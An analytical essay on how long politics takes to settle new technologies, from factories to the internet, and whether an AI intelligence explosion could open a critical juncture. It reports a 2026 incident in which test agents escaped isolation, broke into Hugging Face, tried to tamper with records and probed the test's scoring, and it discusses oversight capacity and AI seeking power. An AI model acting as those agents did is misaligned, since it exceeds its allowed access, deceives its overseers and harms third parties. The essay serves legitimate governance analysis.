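*Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) describes a cycle of about fifty years. It begins with two or three decades of installation, when financiers invest heavily in the new industries and governments mostly don't intervene. Wealth becomes more concentrated, and a financial bubble grows and bursts. The recession that follows, which Perez calls the turning point, gives governments reason to regulate finance and spread the gains more widely. If they succeed, a longer period of deployment follows, in which the whole economy benefits.

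| Revolution | Start | Turning point | Years from start to end of turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early factories and canals | 1771 | 1793–97 | 26 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | 21 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | 20 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | 25 or 35 |
| Computers and telecommunications | 1971 | From 2007, unfinished in 2012 | More than 41 |

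The lag has not steadily shortened by these dates, and the latest cycle is the slowest. Lebdioui (2025), introducing an interview with Perez, still called the present a turning point, though perhaps in a looser sense. If the cycle is still at that turning point, it has already lasted more than fifty years.

Lindvall groups Perez's first four revolutions into two, starting around 1770 and 1875, and adds a third, the computer age, from about 1970. He links them to political transformations in the second half of the nineteenth century, during and after the First World War, and in the late twentieth century. The lags are then roughly 80 years, 40 years and at most 30. So whether the lag clearly shrinks can depend on how a scholar groups the same technologies.

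Perez's turning points are also poor measures of political settlement. She dates them by crashes and recoveries, and an economy can recover while people still disagree about who should govern it. She acknowledges that mass production supported Keynesian democracy, fascism and Soviet socialism, so her fourth turning point ended with three rival systems, two of which later collapsed.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, take decades to raise productivity. Firms have to reorganize their work, and countries have to train large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, for example, but electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920. If Ding is right, even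 a technology that arrives quickly may take a long time to affect politics when it does so by changing who holds wealth.

### Whether the internet has reached a settlement

The table omits an obvious case, computers and the internet. Governments began using computers in the 1950s and 1960s, at first mainly for military purposes, and Lindvall considers them essential to public administration today. The internet has been the subject of sharper political conflict. It reached about a quarter of households, the threshold used above for radio, by 1998 in the United States and by 2000 in the European Union.

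Congress acted before that, passing the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that ban in 1997 but left in place the act's Section 230, which says that online services are not legally responsible for most of what their users post. Congress could instead have followed a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an online service that removed some offensive messages, could be sued as the publisher of the rest. It rejected that approach two years before Google was founded.

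Section 230 has a strong legacy. It has lasted thirty years, and some of the world's largest companies have grown up depending on it. But it is not a settlement, because the main contenders still want to overturn it. Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for its repeal in 2020. Republicans tend to complain that platforms remove too much and Democrats that they remove too little, so the law survives partly because its opponents cannot agree on a replacement.

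The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, comes closer. It gives people rights over the data that organizations hold about them and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It built on a 1995 directive. Most companies now argue about how to apply it rather than whether it should exist, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of it. If the regulation counts as a settlement, the lag is 18 years, but only for personal data.

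The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 deals with what platforms publish and requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks they create. It is too recent to judge, since the Commission issued its first fine under the act, against X, only in December 2025. The American government has denounced the law as censorship.

The internet doesn't continue the trend toward shorter lags from radio to fission. The United States still hasn't settled who is responsible for what people post online, 28 years after the internet came into wide use.

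### AI law in 2026

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, less than two years after the launch of ChatGPT. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Many of these requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

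The US Congress has passed no general law on AI, so states have written their own. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk systems in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

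Even the states' authority to regulate AI is in dispute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Americans are arguing about which level of government should regulate AI as well as what the rules should be, as they did over railway rates in the 1880s.

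### Why an early law may settle little

If we measured the lag only to the first law, it would look short in the nineteenth century too. Parliament limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, thirty-one years before it sent inspectors to enforce such limits, and it began regulating railways in 1840, when most of Britain's network had yet to be built.

Lawmakers who act early have to guess how people will use a technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots that could write essays or computer code. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. An early law may also pass easily because the people it will hurt do not yet know that it will hurt them. They organize once the harm becomes clear, so the main political fight takes place after the law has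 passed.

Some early laws last, as those on radio and fission did. But radio stations needed assigned frequencies, and the American government already owned the nuclear industry in 1946. Neither condition holds for the internet or AI, which can spread without a regulator's help and whose important systems mostly belong to private companies. A long period of revision therefore seems more likely for AI than a quick settlement like the one in 1946, although two successful cases are limited evidence.

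### The cases that nobody chooses

The table includes only technologies that historians noticed because they came before political upheavals, so it cannot show how often a new technology leads to a settlement at all.

The table leaves out technologies such as the telephone, which changed business and private life but which few people credit with a new constitution, border or voting law, even though governments fought over who should own the network. It may still have had less visible political effects. Lindvall thinks telephones helped governments communicate much better in the early twentieth century, and quotes the economist John Hicks asking where modern governments would be without them. But if a technology this widespread produced no critical juncture, we should be wary of assuming that the next major technology will.

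Recent cases are also subject to selection bias, because we can observe only the lags that have ended. Suppose that in every period a third of technologies take 10 years to settle, a third take 50 and a third take 150. By 2026, all the technologies from 1500 have settled, with an average lag of 70 years. Of those from 1950, only the ones with lags of 10 and 50 years have settled, with an average of 30. Of those from 2000, only the ones with lags of 10 years have settled. The average lag therefore appears to have fallen from 70 years to 10, although the actual average is still 70.

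The usual remedy is to record unsettled cases as lasting at least as long as they have so far. The dispute over online speech in the United States would then count as at least 28 years, and the dispute over how many nuclear weapons countries may keep as at least 81. With these cases included, the recent ones no longer all look fast. The adoption studies may have a milder version of the same problem, because a technology from 2009 cannot yet have a lag of 40 years, and there is no estimate for countries it has not reached.

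### What a constant lag would mean

There is strong evidence that technologies reach new countries sooner than they used to, at least for communication technologies. But the record does not establish that the time from wide use to settlement has generally fallen. There are only seven or eight cases, their dates are uncertain, and war determined several of the endings.

Even if the political lag stayed the same, it would cause more trouble as adoption became faster. When a technology took fifty years to spread, governments could watch what happened elsewhere before most of their own citizens were using it. The internet took an average of six years to arrive, which left governments much less time to learn from other countries. Disputes can also accumulate, as Ogburn expected. Americans are still arguing about Section 230 as AI comes into wide use, and courts now have to decide whether that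 1996 law, written for users' messages, also covers text that a company's own model produces.

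## The case for an intelligence explosion as a trigger

Lawmakers have struggled to keep up with AI even though its progress has been fairly steady. They would have much less time if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, imagining a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could design one better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

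*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intelligence explosion is not certain, because improvements may become harder to find. If the first machine raises ability by a half, the next by a quarter, the one after by an eighth, and so on, ability never reaches two and a half times its starting level, even though each machine still leads to a better one.

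### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They compare the growth of human research effort, about 4 per cent a year, with that of AI. Running an AI system of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running such systems grows 2.5-fold, so AI's research effort can grow 25-fold a year. If AI now did 1 per cent as much research as people, it would do about a quarter as much as people after one year and nearly six times as much after two.

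Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow 600-fold over that decade, or slightly less than double every year. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. This scenario does not depend on AI speeding up its own improvement, a feedback loop they consider about as likely as not.

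The estimate depends heavily on how much of research is waiting. If experiments that can't be sped up take a tenth of a project's time, unlimited thinking makes the project at most ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that simulations can replace some experiments, and that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. Their reply is plausible for discoveries, but new weapons and industries also need factories, which take time to build.

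To show what such a pace would mean for politics, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But people would not think any faster. Congress took almost a year after Hiroshima to pass the Atomic Energy Act, and at this pace nearly ten years' worth of new technology would have arrived during the debate.

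### Decisions to make beforehand

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems caused by an intelligence explosion can be left to AI far more capable than people, since many would arise only once such AI existed, but that others need attention sooner. A group could use moderately capable AI to take over a government, and it would then control the more capable AI that might have undone the damage. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Politicians serve terms of several years, so whoever holds office when the explosion begins may make most of the important decisions.

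Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has no reason to share afterwards. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of getting everything.

This argument has a gap, since a country with overwhelming power could break its promise. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model solves the same problem by giving the poor the vote. An agreement on AI would need something equally hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which would help those countries restrain one another but would not bind China.

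### The argument in four premises

In the terms of critical junctures, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI progress speeds up sharply.
2. Faster progress shifts military, economic or informational power.
3. Existing institutions cannot absorb the shift in time.
4. Choices made early in this period persist.

All four have to hold for an intelligence explosion to trigger a critical juncture.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own improvement

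Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any more people or computing power. This happens if

a × b × c > 1.

Here a is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, b is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. The estimates are about 1 for a and about 6.5 for c, so b must be at least 0.15. That means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

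Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were right, each point would have added only 9 per cent to productivity. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

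Their threshold is sensitive to its inputs. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a newer estimate of ten times. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which current systems would already exceed. But research effort has also been growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The recent gain per point could also be higher than the average of 9 per cent. If the last four points had doubled productivity, each would have added 19 per cent. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable judgement based on poor data.

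In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The two companies may benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough, but the paper also recommends that governments supervise them more closely.

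Chan and colleagues mainly examine what would happen after AI took over all AI research. The answer depends on r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster than today within about eighteen months.

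Other obstacles may well stand in the way of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule one out if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the time needed for each round of improvement has received too little attention. If the first round took six months and each later round took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a year, but at most four would fit if every round took at least three months. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. But AI progress doesn't have to become infinite to overwhelm a legislature, and Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite.

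The companies' own figures show rapid automation but a smaller gain in speed. AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at over 90 per cent by November. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1 per cent early in the year to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development.

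Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress as of September. Newer evidence points to more acceleration. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in part because AI systems are helping with the research. They also report that Anthropic expects it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress". But AI handles well-specified tasks best, and people still choose the direction of research. Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for human input.

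Forecasts differ widely. In August 2025 experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different questions, because a system could build a successor without greatly speeding up progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that there is too little evidence for reliable forecasts and that almost all of it comes from what companies choose to publish.

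### Who would gain power

Faster progress makes any lead more valuable. If progress became ten times faster, a company or country with a six-month lead would be ahead by what now takes five years. Chan and colleagues fear that a modest military lead, especially in cyber warfare, could become decisive, and that rivals might attack first to prevent this. They also think automating government could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

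They acknowledge several reasons why power might shift less. Other countries could copy the technology, some advances would help defenders more than attackers, and new inventions would still need experiments and supply chains. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in narrow fields such as programming and mathematics than in all fields at once. That could change cyber warfare while leaving most of the economy largely unchanged.

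In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) apply Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that a critical juncture magnifies small differences between countries. Their historical example is the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europe's people and made labour scarce. They write that lords capped wages in eastern Europe but not in the west. But England also capped wages, in the Statute of Labourers of 1351, and could not enforce the caps for long. The important difference was therefore how much power lords already had over workers, which supports Acemoglu and Robinson's theory better than Nagar and Eaves's account does.

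Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make countries' institutions diverge, partly because it will affect each industry differently and laws change slowly. Access is also very unequal. The United States and China have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, while 2.2 billion people have no internet connection. Governments also disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates sees it mainly as a way to industrialize, while Britain has set up an institute to test it for dangers. Nagar and Eaves predict that countries will diverge most if AI advances quickly and only a few control it, as would probably happen in an intelligence explosion.

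This account of antecedent conditions is useful, but it doesn't establish the claim that AI "will certainly" present a critical juncture if it keeps improving. Most of the examples are policies that a later government could reverse. If a few companies in two countries controlled the most capable AI, many other governments might also have few real choices.

Some evidence from inside AI companies supports the claim that institutions could not keep up. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Evidence from outside the companies is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so even slow institutions can sometimes delay the technology.

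The evidence is weakest on whether early choices would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. But space technology advanced slowly for much of that time. Rules written at the start of an intelligence explosion might be obsolete within months unless they determined who controlled the AI.

### Whether a window was already opening in 2026

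Permissive conditions would include anything that made companies, Washington or Beijing more willing to accept new limits on AI. Several events of 2026 may qualify. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Pistillo and colleagues report broadly similar incidents in 2026 at all the leading AI companies.

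OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again that month after further incidents.

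On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Four days earlier the United States had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

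| Response | Who can enforce it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | OpenAI decides its safeguards are good enough |
| White House accord | Nobody, in law | A signatory ignores it |
| US–China dialogue | Neither government | Either side stops attending |

None of these responses is a binding institution. In November, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that companies' disclosures of how far they had automated research were still voluntary, sporadic and based on their own measures. But informal arrangements can last. Neither Washington nor Moscow had to use the hotline they set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, yet it survived the Cold War. The lack of a new federal law so soon after the July attack proves little, since even the Atomic Energy Act took almost a year.

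The events are stronger evidence of loosening constraints than of the start of a critical juncture. Leading companies accepted costly delays, and two rival governments agreed to talk about a technology in which each wants to lead. But these changes followed security failures by existing AI systems. If they do start a critical juncture, AI already in use will have triggered it, and an intelligence explosion might begin only after the main choices had been made.

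### Proposals for an international agency

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect any company or government AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how companies used the results. Companies and governments would still run the projects themselves, unlike under the authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed in 1946.

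GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, focuses on what such an agency would need rather than on creating one. It recommends auditors inside AI companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and international agreements to slow progress if necessary. It also calls for developing ways to verify those agreements before they are needed. Developing verification first makes sense because neither the United States nor China could safely slow down without knowing whether the other had done the same. Verification would be especially hard in an intelligence explosion driven by better software, since a country could speed up its research in existing data centres, without building anything new for inspectors to find.

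## Where the comparison with past revolutions breaks down

Lessons from printing presses, factories or radio apply to AI only if AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter. Similarly, an AI agency modelled on the one for atomic energy would work only if AI resembled fission in the relevant ways. An intelligence explosion could be much faster than past technological revolutions. It could also leave people with less bargaining power, produce systems that act for themselves, and put the technology in very few hands. Some scholars doubt that AI will spread fast enough for any of this to happen soon.

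### Fast technology and slow political calendars

Britain took 86 years to get from the Reform Act of 1832 to votes for nearly all men in 1918. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts, 86 years' worth of inventions would arrive in under nine years. The table shows three other periods shortened at the same rate, each beside a political timetable.

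| Period | Actual length | Ten times faster | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform Act to votes for nearly all British men, 1832–1918 | 86 years | 8.6 years | A British parliament can last 5 years |
| Common presses to the Peace of Augsburg, 1500–1555 | 55 years | 5.5 years | A US senator serves 6 years |
| Creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission to its power over rates, 1887–1906 | 19 years | 23 months | A member of the US House serves 2 years |
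| Hiroshima to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1945–1957 | 12 years | 14 months | The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force after it opened for signature |

Britain held twenty general elections between the acts of 1832 and 1918. In 8.6 years it would probably hold one or two.

The table does not predict how fast politics would move, because people would not speed up along with their machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 with each technology arriving when it actually did, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that his brother's government would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours.

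But governments can act much faster in an emergency. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March 1933, five days after Roosevelt took office. Congress created a federal agency for airport security about ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even treaties can take effect quickly. The convention that requires governments to notify one another of nuclear accidents was in force about six months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986.

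These examples are encouraging, but each government had a head start or an easy task. Treasury officials from the previous administration had already drafted much of the banking bill, and the convention on accidents committed countries only to sharing information. In the quickest success with fission, the civilian commission took over plants that the army had already built. An emergency is therefore most likely to produce a good institution quickly if the plans and staff are ready before it happens.

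Emergencies also favour whoever is in office. The German parliament passed the Enabling Act 52 days after Hitler became chancellor. Governments tend to postpone elections in an emergency rather than bring them forward, and Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945. Fixed election calendars would not stop governments from acting during an intelligence explosion, but voters might have little say in what those governments did.

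### Whether people would keep their bargaining power

Factory owners needed workers, and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need has done at least as much as elections to make states serve their citizens. If AI did most of the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. This change could happen slowly and without any AI system seizing power.

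Earlier machines did not remove the need for human workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, because people whom machines replaced moved to tasks that machines could not do. AI might leave too few such tasks.

The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which lives mainly on oil or similar income. Such governments can do without most people's taxes and use this income to keep the army and the rich loyal. But they still need human soldiers and police, who can disobey. In the autumn of 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle, an order that obedient machines would have carried out. The sailors' mutiny grew into the revolution that ended Prussia's three-class voting system, which had survived decades of industrial growth.

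*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an Oxford economist's deliberate exploration of a worst case, follows the same reasoning from the side of the elite. It reverses Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise, arguing that an elite that no longer feared strikes or riots would have no reason to keep the concessions it had made. Even a feudal lord depended on peasants, a steward and a blacksmith. Carvalho imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells anything, so it has few ties to anyone else, and the government has no sales or wages to tax.

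His best evidence is about surveillance rather than work. He cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that these purchases helped suppress it.

Losing their jobs could also make people more willing to revolt. In the earlier example of the franchise, a poor worker earned 10 a year and could expect 15 after a successful revolt. Suppose automated policing defeats half of all revolts and the losers get nothing. A revolt is then worth 7.5 on average, less than the 10 the worker already earns, so the worker does not revolt. But if automation also cuts the worker's earnings to 5, revolting is worthwhile again unless the police can defeat more than two thirds of revolts. Automating work would therefore make an elite less safe unless it also had automated force.

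People today also have protections that British mill workers lacked in 1830, including the vote, legal rights and, in many cases, savings. Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, long before it found large oil deposits in 1969. It has remained a democracy and puts much of its oil income into a public fund. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Carvalho writes that the welfare state "cannot be dismantled", which is hard to reconcile with his fear that elites would soon dismantle it.

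Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution only moves the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on them. Legal rights can also be taken away. France took the vote from many men in 1850, and southern American states took it from most black citizens between 1890 and 1908. Southern landowners still relied on black workers, but that was not enough to protect those workers' rights.

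This is probably the most serious difference between AI and earlier technologies, but it depends on AI and robots replacing nearly all workers, including soldiers and police, and they are far from doing that. Norway's experience suggests that spreading ownership and securing rights before that happens would help.

### A technology that can act

Lynn White said that a new device opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. That description fits the printing press and the railway, which could not draft laws or negotiate treaties. But AI systems can already write legal documents, and more capable ones might negotiate and pursue aims of their own.

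In the terms of critical juncture theory, earlier technologies were at most permissive conditions, which make institutional change possible. AI could also be a productive condition by influencing which institutions replace the old ones.

That influence might help, because much of the delay in earlier cases was administrative. Britain's four factory inspectors could visit most mills only occasionally, and the Interstate Commerce Commission lost its power over rates because Congress had written a vague law. AI could check every mill's records each night, or warn legislators about a gap in a bill before they passed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for negotiation and policy advice before an intelligence explosion, and removing rules that would stop governments from using them.

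But the railway companies would have had the same tools, and better drafting does not help much if the other side can also produce better appeals. No software would have persuaded the House of Lords to accept reform in 1831. AI seems likely to shorten the lag caused by slow administration, but not the lag caused by conflict.

Accepting too much help from AI is also risky. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Laws might become so complicated that citizens could follow them only with AI's help. Voters could still remove the politicians, but their successors would get advice from the same systems.

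An AI system could also compete for power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no apparent political aim, but the attack showed that AI systems can coordinate in ways their owners did not intend.

The large corporation is a partial precedent for AI. It can own property, hire lawyers and outlive its founders, and American courts took decades to accept strong controls on it. But people made every decision in a corporation, and a regulator could question them, fine them or send them to prison. An AI system has no similar reason to fear punishment. It is vulnerable because it needs data centres and electricity, which for now belong to people.

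### Few producers and many users

By 1500 most of Europe's large cities had a printing press, so when the emperor banned Luther's works, printers in some cities kept producing them. The most capable AI systems come from a few companies in the United States and China, so in this respect AI is closer to nuclear fission in 1945 than to the printing press.

| | Printing in 1517 | Fission in 1945 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
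|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Private printers in many cities | One government | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| What a rival needs | Type, paper and trained workers | Uranium and enormous plants | Vast numbers of chips to train a system, but only a download to copy a released one |
| What a national ban can stop | Little, because printing moves elsewhere | Nearly all production in that country | Large training runs, but not copies already released |

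Carvalho thinks this concentration could give AI companies great political power. If businesses everywhere relied on a few systems for much of their thinking, the companies that ran them could cut off a country, as if its workers had gone on strike. He expects governments to make matters worse by exempting these companies from ordinary rules to stay ahead of China, and then merging them into the security services.

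Concentration also makes frontier AI easier to control, since a government has only a few companies and large data centres to watch. But these companies are private and can lobby and sue, as the railways did.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the best reason to think the concentration won't last. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that nearly matched the leading American systems at a much lower cost. Carvalho, who finished his essay that month, thought this made cheap and widely available AI much more likely. In that case, no company could threaten a country by withholding access. Chinese companies have continued to release open models, although the most capable systems are still closed.

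*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) finds a similar pattern in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, whose use spread quickly while production stayed concentrated. It also notes that AI differs from fission because a bomb requires rare materials, while a released model costs almost nothing to copy. Treaties like those that worked for nuclear weapons may therefore be too slow.

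However, open models don't spread computing power. A country with a hundredth of America's chips could download the same model but run only about a hundredth as many copies of it. That many copies might be enough for its schools and hospitals, but in an intelligence explosion the number of copies doing research would be decisive. Open models therefore weaken the comparison with fission for everyday uses of AI but leave it fairly strong for AI research.

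### If AI spreads slowly

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change society over decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to use the product, and reorganizing workplaces and laws around it. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages.

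One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a system that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions repeated what doctors already knew. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also studied about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

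"AI as Normal Technology" warns against confusing access with use. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. These figures are two years old and must now be too low, but the distinction still matters. A follow-up in the newsletter of the same name reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day.

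If they are right, industrialization is a better guide to AI than fission. Workers would keep their bargaining power for decades, and governments could learn from one another's mistakes. Wars and economic crises would probably determine when political change came, as they did with the extension of the vote.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for technologies that affect politics by changing who holds wealth, because an industry has to grow before it makes anyone rich or gives workers the power to stop it. The argument is weaker for weapons, which can change politics without spreading through the economy. Fission changed international politics after one government had used it twice, and a powerful cyber weapon would not have to spread widely either. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI's risks arise from deployment, not development. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample,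 since the agents were still being tested.

They also argue that AI could not overcome most of these obstacles by improving itself, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. This is convincing for hospitals but less so for AI research, which AI companies can automate without changing anyone else's workplace. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near self-improving AI, but Anthropic's more recent figures on automated research have weakened that judgement. They accept in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

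The loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues fear could still happen if change is slow, since their scenario is gradual too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that their scenario and others like it are a form of technological determinism, in which each problem makes the others worse and almost nobody fights back. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also expects AI to affect the United States, China and the European Union differently because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

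Jedlička is right that resistance deserves more attention, and opponents of American data centres have already stopped some of them. But his historical examples are less reassuring than they seem, because the Luddites lost even though employers at the time could not do without workers. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but they expect automated security forces to prevent it. Both arguments could be right at different times, because resistance has its best chance while companies and armies still need people.

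Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". The idea has some historical support, since Emperor Francis I rejected a railway for fear that it might bring revolution. A critical juncture could therefore open before AI was in wide use, and the timing test used for earlier technologies would miss it.

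Makrehchi proposes that AI is following the older pattern if schools, labour markets and laws adapt within years, but not if it overwhelms them within months. So far the older pattern fits better. AI laws have been late and governments have postponed some of them, but much the same happened with railways.

### Which historical findings still apply

| Finding from earlier cases | What could be different about AI | Whether it still applies |
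|---|---|---|
| A technology makes change possible but does not choose the new institutions | AI might help to choose them | Yes, as long as people make the decisions |
| Existing institutions shape each country's response | Two countries control most of the computing power | Mostly, but countries that depend on foreign AI have fewer choices |
| Wars and crises often determine when politics changes | An intelligence explosion could itself be the crisis | Partly |
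| A first law often settles little | Rules could be out of date within months | Yes, and probably more strongly |
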